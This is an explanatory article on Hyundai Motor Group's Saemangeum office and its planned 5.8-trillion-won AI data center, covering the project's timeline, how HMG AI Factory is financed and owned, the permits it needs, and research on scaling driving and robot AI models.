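# Hyundai's Saemangeum office and its AI data center project

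## The office opening and what lies behind it

The HMG Saemangeum Office is a site office in Gunsan, a port city on the west coast of South Korea. Hyundai Motor Group, the company behind the Hyundai, Kia and Genesis car brands, opened it on 30 October 2026 to speed up work on an AI data center it wants to build nearby at Saemangeum, on land the state has reclaimed from the sea. An AI data center houses specialized chips for training and running AI models, along with the power and cooling they need. Hyundai says this one will train the AI that drives its cars and moves its robots. The group puts the cost at 5.8 trillion won, roughly $4 billion at the exchange rate in Reuters' February 2026 report *Hyundai Motor Group to invest $6.3 bln in AI data centre*.

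Construction had not begun when the office opened. The group had a staffed office, an investment decision by its main companies, a solar company founded in September and a building permit in progress. The rest of the project was only planned, and most of it still is as of early December 2026. Hyundai plans to break ground in March 2027 and to start regular service in early 2030.

The office serves all of what Hyundai calls the Saemangeum AI Valley, a plan costing about 9 trillion won. The data center is the largest part, and the plan also includes solar power, a hydrogen plant, a robot factory and a small "AI hydrogen city".

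### The ceremony and the work of the office

Hyundai opened the office in Gunsan's Future Mobility Tech Center, which belongs to an institute for automotive technology. *현대차그룹, 새만금사무소 개소…9조 대형 프로젝트 본궤도* (임, 2026) reports that Shin Seung-kyu, vice president at the group's Robotics and Hydrogen Project Management Office, unveiled a signboard at the opening with Moon Seong-yo, head of the national agency for Saemangeum; Lee Won-taek, governor of North Jeolla Province; and Kim Jae-jun, mayor of Gunsan. Moon and Lee both took office after Hyundai signed its agreement on the project with the government in February.

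The resident staff will mostly do administrative work. According to *현대차그룹, 새만금 AI 데이터센터 내년 착공…9조원 투자 속도* (송, 2026), they will help with site permits and the start of construction, track open problems, handle contact with the ministries and manage the timetable of each project in the Valley. According to the city of Gunsan, as reported by 임, they will also negotiate on site with local authorities over permits for the later factories and better living conditions in the area. The work on living conditions probably has more to do with the robot factory than with the data center, since data centers employ few people once they are running.

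Hyundai wanted staff in Gunsan in October because construction was planned to start in about five months and the detailed design still had to be done. The building permit was also still in progress on the day of the ceremony, and the city expected to finish the paperwork within two months, by the end of the year.

Shin called the office "a symbol of the will to carry the project through without wavering". "Symbol" is a fair word, because an office costs little next to a data center and is easy to close, so opening one is weak evidence that the data center will be built. Mayor Kim thanked Hyundai for acting on its investment promise and offered fast permits in return, which help the project more than a symbolic office does.

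### What Hyundai decided the same day

The weightier news of 30 October was financial. Hyundai announced that its main companies had made their final decision to invest in the data center, and that it would found two new companies in November to carry out the work, as 함 (2026), in *현대차그룹, 새만금 9조 AI 밸리 본격화…데이터센터 착수·현장사무소 개소*, also reports. It named five of these affiliates, that is, companies of the same group with their own management and shareholders:

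- Hyundai Motor makes cars, trucks and buses and is the best known company of the group.
- Kia is the group's second large carmaker.
- Hyundai Mobis makes car parts, from brakes and lamps to electronics, much of it for the first two.
- Hyundai Engineering and Construction builds large works such as power plants, bridges and apartment blocks.
- Hyundai AutoEver provides the group with software and IT services, including cloud computing and the servers behind it.

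Three of the five, then, would mainly be customers for the computing power, while the other two work in trades the project needs. AutoEver's board of directors had already voted to take part in one of the two new companies.

Both are to be special purpose companies, meaning companies set up to own and finance a single project, with their own shareholders and debts. Lenders decide whether to lend based mainly on the project's income and assets. If the project fails, shareholders normally lose only what they invested, unless they have guaranteed the debts. Outsiders can also buy a share of the project without buying shares in a carmaker.

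Hyundai wants to divide the work between a data center company, which will build the facility and its infrastructure, and a GPU service company, which will buy the chips and sell access to them. According to 송, the group expects each company to move faster alone because construction and computer operations require different specialists. *Hyundai accelerates AI data center push with new Saemangeum office* (Byun, 2026) says the Gunsan office "houses" the two companies, but neither existed yet on the day of the ceremony. Hyundai was still discussing technical cooperation with foreign firms, and loans with the state-owned Korea Development Bank and others.

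### GPUs and physical AI

The chips are GPUs, or graphics processing units. Engineers first designed them to draw images on a screen, which means doing the same simple calculation for many points at once. Training an AI model is similar work. The computer runs examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and then slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model, of which there may be billions. It repeats this over an enormous number of examples. Nearly all of the computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, and a GPU divides those multiplications among thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time.

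A single GPU is far too slow for the largest models, so operators connect thousands of them through a fast network to work on one model together. The chips draw a lot of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat, which is why power and cooling matter as much in an AI data center as the computers. In its February plan, Hyundai Motor Group (2026) set a target of 50,000 GPUs for Saemangeum, to be reached in phases.

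Hyundai wants to use the GPUs to train what the industry calls physical AI. 설 (2026), in *현대차, AI 직접 만든다⋯새만금 500MW 데이터센터에 엔비디아 GPU 확보*, describes it as AI that perceives the real world, makes a judgment and directly moves a machine such as a car or a robot. A person can read and disregard a chatbot's text, but a driving model turns the steering wheel without anyone checking its decision first.

The data center trains such a model, and a finished copy then runs on a small computer inside the car or robot, because a car cannot wait for a reply from a data center in Gunsan before it brakes. Hyundai has chosen separate products for these tasks from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips. In the announcement of their partnership, Hyundai Motor Group (2025) listed one Nvidia platform for training models, a second for simulating factories and roads, and a third as the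 "brain" on board the vehicle. The Saemangeum project concerns the first two. A delay there could hold up the next version of a car's software, but cars already on the road would keep running.

### Saemangeum

Saemangeum is an area of former tidal flats and shallow sea in North Jeolla Province, about 200 kilometers south of Seoul, where the Mangyeong and Dongjin rivers flow into the Yellow Sea. The South Korean state began building a seawall across the mouth of the bay in 1991, from Gunsan in the north to Buan County in the south, and finished it in 2010. The wall is about 33 kilometers long, among the longest in the world.

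The seawall keeps out the tide, but contractors still have to raise the ground behind it with sand and soil, parcel by parcel, before anyone can lay roads and foundations. Part of the enclosed area is to remain a lake. The whole site covers about 400 square kilometers of land and water, which fnnews (2026) compares to 140 times the area of Yeouido, an island in Seoul. The state at first wanted the land mainly for farming. It later turned to industry, energy and tourism, with slow results, and an industry official whom fnnews quotes described investment there as stalled before Hyundai came.

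The Saemangeum Development and Investment Agency, a national body, has run the development since 2013. It plans land use, looks for investors and handles the approvals they need. The agency, headed by Moon Seong-yo, is the office's most important counterpart, along with the province and the city.

Hyundai Motor Group wants 1.124 million square meters for the entire AI Valley, less than 0.3 percent of Saemangeum. The group said it chose the site for its plentiful renewable energy and its rail, port and air connections. A reclaimed plain by the sea plausibly offers sunshine and empty land, but it is harder to tell whether these can provide a reliable power supply for a data center.

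### From the Nvidia agreement to the office

The project took about a year to get from a general understanding about chips to an address in Gunsan.

- 31 October 2025: Hyundai, Nvidia and the South Korean science ministry signed a memorandum of understanding on physical AI. Hyundai and Nvidia said that they aimed to use 50,000 GPUs of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and the partners spoke of about $3 billion of investment in the field in Korea. Hyundai Motor Group mentioned data centers "in the region" but named no site.
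- 27 February 2026: Hyundai signed a second memorandum, with the government and the province, and this one put the data center at Saemangeum. President Lee Jae-myung and the group's executive chair, Chung Euisun, both attended.
- June 2026: Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, agreed to cooperate on the Saemangeum project, as 양 (2026), in *엔비디아 품은 현대차 '새만금 AI'···'피지컬 AI' 거점 기대*, reports. The government was loosening rules for the area at about the same time.
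- 12 August 2026: Jin Eun-sook, who runs information technology at Hyundai Motor and Kia, said that the group had chosen a site of 500 megawatts, a measure of electrical power, and that the data center would stand there by 2030.
- September 2026: Hyundai founded a special purpose company for 200 megawatts of solar power. The data center entered the building review, in which experts examine a design before the authorities decide on the permit.
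- 29 October 2026: Chang Jae-hoon, the group's vice chair, reported on progress at a meeting that the governing Democratic Party held at Saemangeum.
- 30 October 2026: Hyundai opened the office and announced the investment decision of its affiliates.

The two memoranda deserve less weight than a president's attendance suggests, because such documents normally record what the parties intend and do not oblige anyone to build. Gunsan calls the February document an "investment agreement", while Hyundai Motor Group called it a memorandum of understanding. The visible progress between February and September was organizational. Hyundai set up a unit for the project and joined a government task force on permits and infrastructure, according to 최 (2026), in *현대차그룹, 9조원 투자 '새만금 AI 밸리' 구축 속도*. At the October meeting, Chang asked for more help of this kind, arguing that support from the government and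 parliament would draw other companies to Saemangeum too.

### Since the opening

On 5 November AutoEver disclosed that the GPU service company had been registered as HMG AI Factory, a name that had been provisional until then. *현대오토에버, 'HMG AI 팩토리' 설립 완료…인프라 전문가 권혁민 대표 선임* (남, 2026) describes its business as renting out computing power, so that customers can use expensive GPUs without buying them. The company makes no goods despite its name; Nvidia and Hyundai had already used the term "AI factory" for their computing project in 2025. Its first chief executive, Kwon Hyuk-min, previously led the server technology office in AutoEver's cloud division.

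HMG AI Factory started with a registered capital of about 2.9 billion won (some $2 million), enough to buy only a small number of GPUs. AutoEver and the other shareholders are to pay in the rest over several years. The company plans to do business from other locations until the data center is complete, so the first computing power Hyundai gets from the project may not come from Saemangeum.

Three weeks later, on 26 November, the National Growth Fund, a state-backed fund for advanced industries, approved a package of 2.2 trillion won for HMG AI Factory. That total includes money from Hyundai's own affiliates and from private lenders. *국민성장펀드, 현대차·대한항공 첨단사업 지원⋯총 4.3조 승인* (도, 2026) puts the public part at about 1.2 trillion won, most of it a loan. HMG AI Factory is to spend the package on about 20,000 GPUs, two fifths of the number in the February plan, and lease them to Hyundai Motor, Kia and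 other group companies.

This is the firmest commitment from outside the group so far, but it is for chips, which can go into any suitable building. The company that has to build the data center at Saemangeum was also due to be set up in November, but neither 남 nor 도 mentions its founding.

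## What is to be built, who owns it and when it is due

HMG AI Factory's 2.2 trillion won package is about a quarter of the cost of the entire Saemangeum AI Valley. The provincial government describes it as the first project within the 9 trillion won plan, so the money is presumably part of that total. For most of the rest, Hyundai and the authorities have announced only sums and dates, and their accounts do not always agree.

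### Five parts, 8.9 trillion won

Hyundai Motor Group divided the budget into five parts in February and gave dates for four of them. Hyundai and the city of Gunsan have since narrowed several of those dates, the city most recently in October, according to 임.

| Part | Budget (trillion won) | Planned start | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI data center | 5.8 | March 2027 | 2029, regular service in early 2030 |
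| Solar power | 1.3 | late 2027 | 2029, growing to about a gigawatt by 2035 |
| Hydrogen plant | 1.0 | late 2027 | first operation in 2029, expansion later |
| Robot factory and parts suppliers | 0.4 | 2028 | 2029 |
| AI hydrogen city | 0.4 | open | open |
| Total | 8.9 | | |

Hyundai rounds the total to 9 trillion won. *민주 메가성장특위 새만금 첫 방문…현대차 투자 이행 '탄력'* (김, 2026) reports that North Jeolla Province uses the exact figure of 8.9 trillion.

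The data center takes 65 percent of the money. Besides the GPUs, Hyundai wants it to hold a very large store of data for training models, running automated factories and developing "software-defined vehicles", cars whose functions the maker can change through software updates.

Hyundai has been involved in a 99-megawatt solar plant since 2021 and wants to reach roughly ten times that capacity by 2035. The solar company it founded in September is responsible for 200 megawatts, which leaves about four fifths of the planned capacity with no company responsible for it yet.

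The hydrogen plant is a large electrolyzer, a machine that splits water with electricity. Hyundai has chosen a type with a polymer membrane. On one side of the membrane, the current splits water into oxygen, protons and electrons. The protons pass through the membrane while the electrons travel around it through a wire, and they combine into hydrogen gas on the other side. Hyundai plans a capacity of 200 megawatts, measured by the power the plant draws. The group wants to sell the hydrogen as fuel for trams, buses and on-demand transport.

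Hyundai wants to make about 30,000 robots a year in the robot factory, some of them to order for other companies, as a "foundry". It also plans a zone for car-parts suppliers that want to move into robot parts.

The hydrogen city is the vaguest of the five. Hyundai describes a place that runs on locally made hydrogen and uses AI in transport, logistics and public safety. But 400 billion won is too little to build a city, so the money would more likely pay for demonstration systems in a district that others develop. Hyundai does say that it wants to use what it learns at Saemangeum to sell such systems abroad.

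The land figures are harder to reconcile than the budget. The data center has a plot of 150,312 square meters, according to *새만금개발청, 현대차그룹 'AI 데이터센터' 건축심의 본격 착수* (김, 2026). That is about 13 percent of the 1.124 million square meters Hyundai wants for the Valley. Gunsan lists the solar plant among the facilities on the Valley's land. Yet solar panels on open ground need roughly 10,000 square meters per megawatt, so the first 200 megawatts would take up about 2 million square meters, nearly twice the area for all five parts of the Valley. Most of the panels presumably have to go elsewhere at Saemangeum, on other land or on the water.

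### HMG AI Factory and its shareholders

The best figures on ownership come from AutoEver, the group's listed IT company. Its board approved the investment on the day the Gunsan office opened, according to 이데일리's *현대오토에버, 새만금 AI 인프라 사업에 1146억 출자* (2026). AutoEver will pay 114.608 billion won for 1,146,080 shares, a 26 percent stake, in six installments between 2026 and 31 December 2031, according to the filing reported in *현대오토에버, 새만금 AI 데이터센터 1146억원 투자…GPUaaS 사업 진출* (남, 2026). Both the timing and the size of the stake may still change.

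The sum equals 6.1 percent of AutoEver's equity (its assets minus its debts). That is a serious commitment for the company, though it averages only about 19 billion won a year. Renting out computing power is a new business for AutoEver, which until now has mostly built and run IT systems for others and developed software for cars.

The filing's price of 114.608 billion won for a 26 percent stake also implies total equity of 440.8 billion won (114.608 ÷ 0.26). Four weeks later, the National Growth Fund approved a package with exactly that amount of equity. The match makes it likely that Hyundai was already counting on the state as a shareholder when AutoEver's board voted.

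도 reports how the equity divides. Hyundai's affiliates are to pay 224.8 billion won and the Advanced Strategic Industry Fund, the public money behind the National Growth Fund, 216 billion. Subtracting AutoEver's part gives the following picture:

| Shareholder of HMG AI Factory | Planned equity (billion won) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai AutoEver | 114.6 | 26% |
| Other Hyundai affiliates | 110.2 | 25% |
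| Advanced Strategic Industry Fund | 216.0 | 49% |
| Total | 440.8 | 100% |

It is unclear who is behind the 25 percent. The other four affiliates decided to invest in the data center project, but they could be investing in HMG AI Factory, the data center company or both. For the two carmakers, 110 billion won would be a small investment.

Hyundai would keep control with 51 percent, as long as its affiliates vote together. But the state fund would be the largest single shareholder, with nearly twice AutoEver's stake. If its shares carry ordinary voting rights, it could also block changes to the company's articles, which require two thirds of the votes under Korean law.

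The company's initial registered capital, 2.9 billion won in early November, was less than 1 percent of the planned equity.

The equity is also only a fifth of the package, and the rest is loans, so Hyundai's affiliates put up about 10 percent of the 2.2 trillion won. The 9 trillion won that Hyundai speaks of "investing" at Saemangeum is the cost of the projects, and its companies will not pay all of it from their own cash. They may well still end up paying for most of the GPUs, because HMG AI Factory will need their leasing fees to repay its lenders.

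None of this money pays for the building. If the data center's budget of 5.8 trillion won includes the GPUs, as the Saemangeum agency's description suggests, the package leaves 3.6 trillion won for the building, the power and cooling equipment and the remaining GPUs. That looks tight, because another 30,000 GPUs would cost 3.3 trillion won at the package's price per GPU. Hyundai will need a bigger budget or have to buy fewer GPUs unless prices fall or the package covers more than chips.

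### The data center company

Financing is probably another reason for having two companies, besides the need for different specialists. A data center building can last for decades, while GPUs lose much of their value within a few years as faster ones come out. Lenders want their money back while the asset is still worth something, so a loan for GPUs has to be shorter than a loan for a building. With two companies, each can borrow on terms that suit what it owns.

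The split also lets HMG AI Factory start at other sites before the building is ready. But the data center company will earn nothing from a finished building that has no GPUs in it, so it will need a tenant, and HMG AI Factory is the obvious one. If HMG AI Factory became the tenant, the carmakers' fees would ultimately have to support both companies.

Hyundai met its November date for HMG AI Factory, but there is still no confirmation that it has founded the data center company.

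The mistaken impression that both companies already existed on 30 October may come from the headline of 권 (2026), *현대차그룹, 새만금 AI 데이터센터 법인 출범*, which means that the data center company "launches". The article itself gives November as the date, as does 함. 권's newspaper belongs to the same media group as The Korea Herald, which published Byun's English article. AutoEver's filing of the same day also describes HMG AI Factory as a company still to be founded.

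The missing confirmation matters for the schedule because, according to 송, Hyundai wanted to found the companies before completing the detailed design and the main permits, and then start construction in March 2027. Even if both companies existed by the end of November, that left about four months for the design and permits. If the data center company is founded late, Hyundai will have to let another affiliate proceed with the design or accept a later start.

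Its financing is also less advanced than HMG AI Factory's. Hyundai signed a memorandum of understanding with state-owned lenders for the Saemangeum project on 6 April (Financial Services Commission, *FSC Chairman delivers congratulatory remarks at MOU signing*, 2026), but this had not yet led to loans by the end of October. HMG AI Factory went from the same stage to an approved package within a month, so the building's loans could follow quickly too. However, the building is a riskier project for a lender because it depends on permits and a grid connection.

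### Permits before March 2027

The data center has passed its building review. The Saemangeum agency announced the start on 24 September, and the review committee approved the design on 16 October.

The design is for a two-storey building with 101,950 square meters of floor space, about the area of 14 football pitches. For the review, the agency appointed 25 outside experts and 5 members who sit on the committee because of the posts they hold. Their fields included architecture, structural safety, town planning, landscape, construction, disaster prevention and traffic. They worked from written documents.

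Seven of the 30 were traffic specialists. The agency attributed this to the building's size, saying it wanted to avoid congestion around any facility with more than 43,000 square meters of floor space. Few people drive to a data center, so this concern makes more sense for a shopping center. A data center does need a lot of electricity, but the agency did not name electricity among the committee's fields. A separate procedure, the grid impact assessment, determines whether a large new user may connect to the grid.

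After passing the review, Hyundai still needs a building permit and a contract to move into the industrial complex where the plot lies before it can build. The agency wants to grant the permit by the end of December and is handling the two in parallel to save time.

The site may also need work. The Korea Rural Community Corporation, a state company that develops land and water for farming, presented its plan for preparing the ground when politicians from the governing party visited on 29 October. The province also lists power and water supply among the tasks it still has to manage for the project.

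Judging by the permits, a start in March 2027 looks realistic. The review finished in October as planned, and the agency that handles the building permit is also responsible for attracting investors to Saemangeum. Contractors can also begin earthworks before engineers finish the detailed design. For that reason, a start in March would be weak evidence that the data center will be running three years later. Orders for transformers and cooling equipment would be better evidence, because this equipment is expensive and takes a long time to deliver.

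Hyundai wants to begin the Valley's solar and hydrogen plants in stages from late 2027, about nine months after work on the data center is due to start. The robot factory has the tightest planned schedule, with at most two years to build it, starting in 2028 and finishing in 2029.

### Figures that do not match

Official and press accounts differ on when Hyundai will have spent the money. In February, fnnews' *Hyundai Motor Group to Invest 9 Trillion Won Over Five Years* (2026) reported that the whole sum would be spent within five years. The province says the investment will run until 2035. Hyundai Motor Group said it would start in 2026 but gave no end date.

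Both dates probably come from Hyundai. The group calls Saemangeum a core part of its five-year program to invest 125.2 trillion won in South Korea from 2026 through 2030. Its target date for a gigawatt of solar power is 2035. The province's date seems safer for the full 8.9 trillion won, because that sum includes the solar budget and Hyundai also wants to enlarge the hydrogen plant after 2029. Most of the money could still be spent by 2030, since the data center accounts for so much of it.

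Hyundai's stated date for the data center has moved from 2029 to 2030. In February Hyundai aimed to complete it by 2029. In August the group's IT chief, Jin Eun-sook, spoke of 2030, as 설 reports, and in October the group promised regular service in early 2030. These statements are compatible if contractors finish the building in late 2029 and engineers then spend some months installing and testing the computers. But if "complete" in February meant a working data center, the project is already slightly behind schedule. Hyundai has not announced a delay, and the difference is too small to conclude much from.

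Full capacity may come later than either date. AutoEver's last installment is due at the end of 2031, almost two years after the planned opening. That schedule may reflect a plan to keep adding GPUs after the opening, or only a decision to spread shareholders' payments over a long period.

The number of GPUs is the more important discrepancy because it affects how much computing power Hyundai gets. The Saemangeum agency was still quoting the February target of 50,000 in September, but Hyundai did not repeat it on 30 October. 남 noted that day that the number of GPUs, the way the service would start and the proportion of customers from outside the group were still undisclosed. The package for about 20,000 GPUs followed in November.

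The simplest explanation is that these 20,000 GPUs are the first phase. Nothing suggests that Hyundai has given up its target of 50,000, but it has not shown how it will pay for the other 30,000. The number of GPUs is also a poor measure of computing power, since a GPU from 2030 should be far more powerful than one from 2026. Hyundai could end up with fewer than 50,000 and still have more computing power than it expected in February. The February target had no deadline, so Hyundai would not miss it by opening the data center on time in 2030 with 20,000 GPUs.

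## Hyundai's case for training its own driving and robot AI

The 30,000 GPUs that Hyundai has yet to pay for will be useful only if the group has enough work for them, and that work is supposed to come from a change of business. Executive chair Chung Euisun told a summit in San Francisco on 24 July 2026 that Hyundai was turning into a "physical AI solution company". According to 송's July article on the speech, Chung wants to put AI into single machines such as cars and robots first, then whole factories, and eventually city infrastructure.

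Hyundai's executives have made the case for the data center in pieces. At its strongest, it runs like this:

1. Customers will increasingly choose a car or a robot for how well its AI drives or works, and less for the hardware.
2. Hyundai therefore has to own that AI. A supplier could sell the same AI to every competitor and would keep much of the profit.
3. This kind of AI improves with data and computing power. Hyundai can collect data from its cars, robots and factories, and better products will bring in more of it. Chung calls this a "data flywheel".
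4. So the group needs a very large computer, and needs it for many years.

The first two premises are predictions about the market. Hyundai's hardware still sells well. Lee (2026) notes in *Hyundai Motor Group chief marks 6 years at helm* that Hyundai Motor and Kia ranked third in the world by vehicle sales for four years in a row through 2025. Lee also describes making money from robotics and self-driving as Chung's next challenge, so the new business is still unproven.

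Hyundai's deals also weaken the second premise. It plans to build Ioniq 5 electric cars in Georgia for Waymo, the robotaxi company of Google's parent Alphabet, and Waymo will drive them with its own AI. Hyundai can evidently earn something from self-driving cars without owning the AI. Hyundai could reply that it does not want to become a contract manufacturer, since Waymo could take its next order elsewhere.

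Researchers have tested the third premise, and the case for a big data center depends on it more than on the others.

### What Hyundai builds and what it buys

Hyundai wants to develop only some of its AI itself. In August 2026, IT chief Jin Eun-sook divided the company's AI into "upstream" and "downstream", 설 reports. Upstream is everything that goes into products, such as self-driving and robotics, and Hyundai develops it in-house, starting from the foundation model, the large general model that engineers later adapt to particular tasks. Downstream is AI for office work such as personnel, planning and writing documents, where Hyundai uses what other companies have already built well.

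The main downstream product is H Chat Pro, an assistant that employees use in research, manufacturing and overseas repair, and to answer customer reviews. Jin said Hyundai protects its data in H Chat Pro through contracts with the providers and logs of what employees do.

The split makes sense because office tools such as a personnel chatbot don't give people a reason to buy a Kia. It also means that office AI doesn't help justify the Saemangeum data center, so nearly all the demand for its GPUs has to come from cars, robots and factories.

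However, "in-house" AI can still be built on other companies' models. In its October 2025 announcement with Nvidia, Hyundai Motor Group said it was developing its own language models with Nvidia's open models and tools, partly for in-car assistants. Boston Dynamics, the group's American robot maker, is working with Google DeepMind on the AI for its robots. Hyundai could take another company's finished model, train it further on its own data and reasonably call the result its own. That would take far less computing power than training a model from scratch.

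### From a clip to a new driving model

Older self-driving systems consist of separate modules. One finds the objects around the car, another predicts where they will go, and a third chooses a path. An end-to-end system replaces them with a single trained model that turns sensor input into driving actions. Engineers no longer have to decide what one module passes to the next, but they find it harder to tell why the model made a mistake.

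Hyundai wants the data center to train and test such models around the clock, according to 송. The goal is "Level 4", meaning a car that drives itself within a defined area without needing a person to take over. Suppose a Hyundai test car is driving through Seoul when a scooter comes out from behind a bus, and the driver brakes hard. The clip would go through roughly these steps:

1. **Recording.** The car stores what its sensors measured, along with its speed, steering and braking. It cannot upload everything, so software picks out clips with something unusual in them, such as hard braking.
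2. **Sorting and labeling.** The data center discards near-duplicates and marks the road users in the rest. At Waymo, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *STELLAR*, had people label a small part of the data and trained an "autolabeler" on it to do the remainder. The autolabeler has an easier job than the car, because it can also use the frames from after the scooter appeared.
3. **Training.** The model receives the first few seconds of the clip and learns to output the path the driver took in the next few. This is imitation learning, and the driver's own braking serves as the correct answer.
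4. **Adding rare events.** Engineers rebuild the scene in a simulator and change it, so that the scooter comes faster, or at night, or in heavy rain. These variants are synthetic data.
5. **Testing.** The new model drives through thousands of simulated scenes, including ones that earlier versions failed.
6. **Release.** Engineers shrink the model until it runs on the car's computer, try it on real roads and send it out as a software update. The updated cars then record new clips.

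Hyundai needs the fourth step because real driving is mostly uneventful. *PAD* (2026), a paper on choosing training data for self-driving cars, describes fleet data as costly, limited to the places where the fleet drives, and short of dangerous events. Simulation can fill the gap, but *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) warns that simulated road users must behave realistically. If simulated scooter riders always swerve the same way, the model will learn to rely on that.

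The kind of testing in step five matters a lot. In an open-loop test, the model only predicts what the driver did in a recording, so its mistakes don't affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, its actions move the simulated car, so a small error at the start can put the car in the wrong lane ten seconds later.

*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) shows how large the difference between open-loop and closed-loop retraining can be. The researchers looked for dangerous scenes that driving models failed, then retrained the models. One model, AutoVLA, got through 59.5 percent of these scenes safely before retraining. Its rate fell to 22.7 percent after open-loop retraining but reached 78.5 percent after two rounds of closed-loop retraining. A second model, ReCogDrive, improved from 15.3 to 42.9 percent with open-loop retraining and to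 85.9 percent after the closed-loop rounds.

This is good evidence for the loop Hyundai wants to run at Saemangeum. It also shows that the loop can do harm if engineers build it badly, whatever computer it runs on. AutoVLA made slightly less progress in harmless versions of the same scenes than it had before any retraining, so it had probably become a little too cautious.

### Robots and digital twins

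For robots, Hyundai is interested in vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction such as "put the shoes on the rack" and output the robot's next movements.

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes one in detail. Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and cars, started from Qwen3-VL, an existing model for images and text, and added a second network that generates movements. During training, the computer takes a recorded movement *a* and mixes it with random noise *ε*:

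x = τ·a + (1 − τ)·ε

Here τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to almost 1 (nearly the recorded movement). The network learns in which direction to change *x* to bring it closer to the recorded movement. When the robot is working, the network starts from pure noise and follows these directions in five steps to produce a short sequence of movements suited to what the robot's cameras show.

The training had two stages. In the first, the model learned from more than 100,000 hours of recordings of people doing things with handheld grippers, which resemble a robot's hand but can be used without a robot. Another AI model labeled the clips with descriptions of what happened in them, which took about two weeks for the whole collection. In the second stage, the model trained on about 10,000 hours of mostly robot data to learn to control actual robots and follow ordinary instructions.

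Hyundai also wants to train robots in a digital twin, a simulated copy of a real place. A robot can drop a simulated car door a thousand times without damaging anything, and thousands of simulated robots can practice at once. Hyundai Motor Group plans to build digital twins of its factories, where engineers can check a robot's tasks, movements and safety before it goes onto the production line. In 2025, the group was also testing digital twins of regional roads for its driving models. Simulators are weakest at reproducing touch and friction, so a robot that inserts a simulated plug perfectly may still fail with a real one.

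A third use of the data center is ordinary car development, from early design sketches to simulations of crashes, airflow and battery cooling. Engineers already run these simulations by dividing the car into many small cells and solving physical equations for each. An AI model trained on finished simulations can estimate the result for a new shape much faster, and engineers then run the full simulation only for the best designs. This work probably needs few GPUs compared with training driving models.

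### Does more computing power make a better driver?

In a scaling study, researchers train the same kind of model many times while varying its size, the amount of data and the computing power. They often find a power law, in which every tenfold increase in computing power removes the same percentage of the avoidable error. Models keep improving as long as the law holds, but each further step takes ten times as much computing power as the one before.

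The most thorough study of this kind for driving is Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025). It trained 84 models on 447,000 hours of human driving, or about 51 years nonstop. The models had between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They received a description of the lanes, traffic lights and positions of road users rather than raw camera images, so they were not end-to-end models. From five seconds of this data, they predicted how up to eight road users would move over the next eleven seconds.

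The researchers set seven budgets of computing power, the largest more than a hundred times the smallest, and looked for the best model at each. The error followed this curve:

L(C) = a·C^b + L∞

*C* is the computing power used for training, and *b* is negative, so the first term shrinks as *C* grows. L∞ is the part of the error that remains no matter how much computing power one adds.

They then let the models drive in a closed-loop simulator for 30 seconds at a time. A model failed a scene if it caused a collision or drove a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. The number of failures fell as computing power increased, in much the same way as the prediction error. Hyundai needs this result because a carmaker cares about prediction errors only indirectly, through their effect on crashes.

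The study is weaker support for Hyundai's case at Saemangeum's scale. Its curve was already flattening toward its floor. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that limited data, overlapping examples and simplified scene descriptions caused the flattening, in which case better data would lower the floor. They also caution that their compute budgets covered too narrow a range to establish a power law for driving failures.

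The paper's most useful finding for Hyundai is how to divide extra computing power between model size and training data. As computing power (C) increased, the best model size grew with C^0.63 and the best number of training examples with C^0.44. With ten times the computing power, the best model would therefore be about 4.3 times larger and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same computing power, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed far more data.

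Small models suit a carmaker because they fit on a cheap computer in the car. The need for data is a bigger problem. Hyundai would need an enormous amount of driving data to make good use of its GPUs, and an ordinary customer's car only helps if it has suitable cameras and its owner agrees to share the recordings. The other road users in those recordings are also useful for training. Baniodeh and colleagues estimated that ten miles driven by other vehicles within view of the sensors improved the model as much as two or three miles driven by the recording car itself. All of their recordings came from Waymo's own vehicles, though, so other vehicles' driving could be less useful when recorded by Hyundai's cameras.

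Li and colleagues studied the step before planning, which is finding objects with cameras, radar and laser sensors. They trained models of 25 million to 483 million parameters on up to 51 million examples. Bigger models and more data always helped, but the gains shrank faster than is usual with language models. The researchers attributed the shrinking gains from data to errors in the automatically generated labels and to how repetitive driving is, since another clip of a quiet highway adds little new information.

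### When more of the same data stops helping

In studies with much less data, improvement has leveled off much earlier. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained driving models by imitation on growing numbers of nine-second scenes, and the models stopped improving much after about 20,000 scenes.

The researchers also examined what the models had learned, using simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal numbers where nearby vehicles would be in one to four seconds. With more data, the models got better at ignoring distant vehicles. But before near-collisions, information about the dangerous vehicle appeared too late to be useful. When the researchers corrected the internal prediction by hand, the planned path became safer. More data from uneventful driving would probably not have taught the models to register dangerous vehicles in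 time.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to drive by trial and error in a simulator, did better in the same study. With only 10,000 scenes, these models collided much less often than the models trained by imitation and covered 99 percent of the distance to their goals. This is one of the better arguments for Hyundai's plan, since a simulator uses computing power to generate driving experience that a fleet would otherwise have to collect. It is a weaker argument for a data center of this size, because Jeon and colleagues did the work at two universities.

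A model's design can also change the point at which more data starts to help less. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) compared planners that output a single best path with "diffusion" planners, which can represent several reasonable paths. The single-path planners improved more slowly beyond about 8,000 scenes. The diffusion planners started out worse but kept improving at a steady rate up to the largest dataset tested.

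Choosing data carefully can also reduce the amount needed for training. In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) sorted driving data into groups, estimated how much each group improved the model and kept adding data from the most useful one. Their method beat other selection methods with up to 80 percent less data. Three of the five researchers work only at Nvidia, which has little reason to promote smaller training runs, so the result is unlikely to be marketing.

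*DriveZero* (2026) added simulated scenes to its training data and scored 95.3 points on a common driving benchmark, above the human driver's 94.8. However, *Lao Siji* (2026) reports that scores on this benchmark are a poor guide to how well a model drives in a closed loop, where its own mistakes add up.

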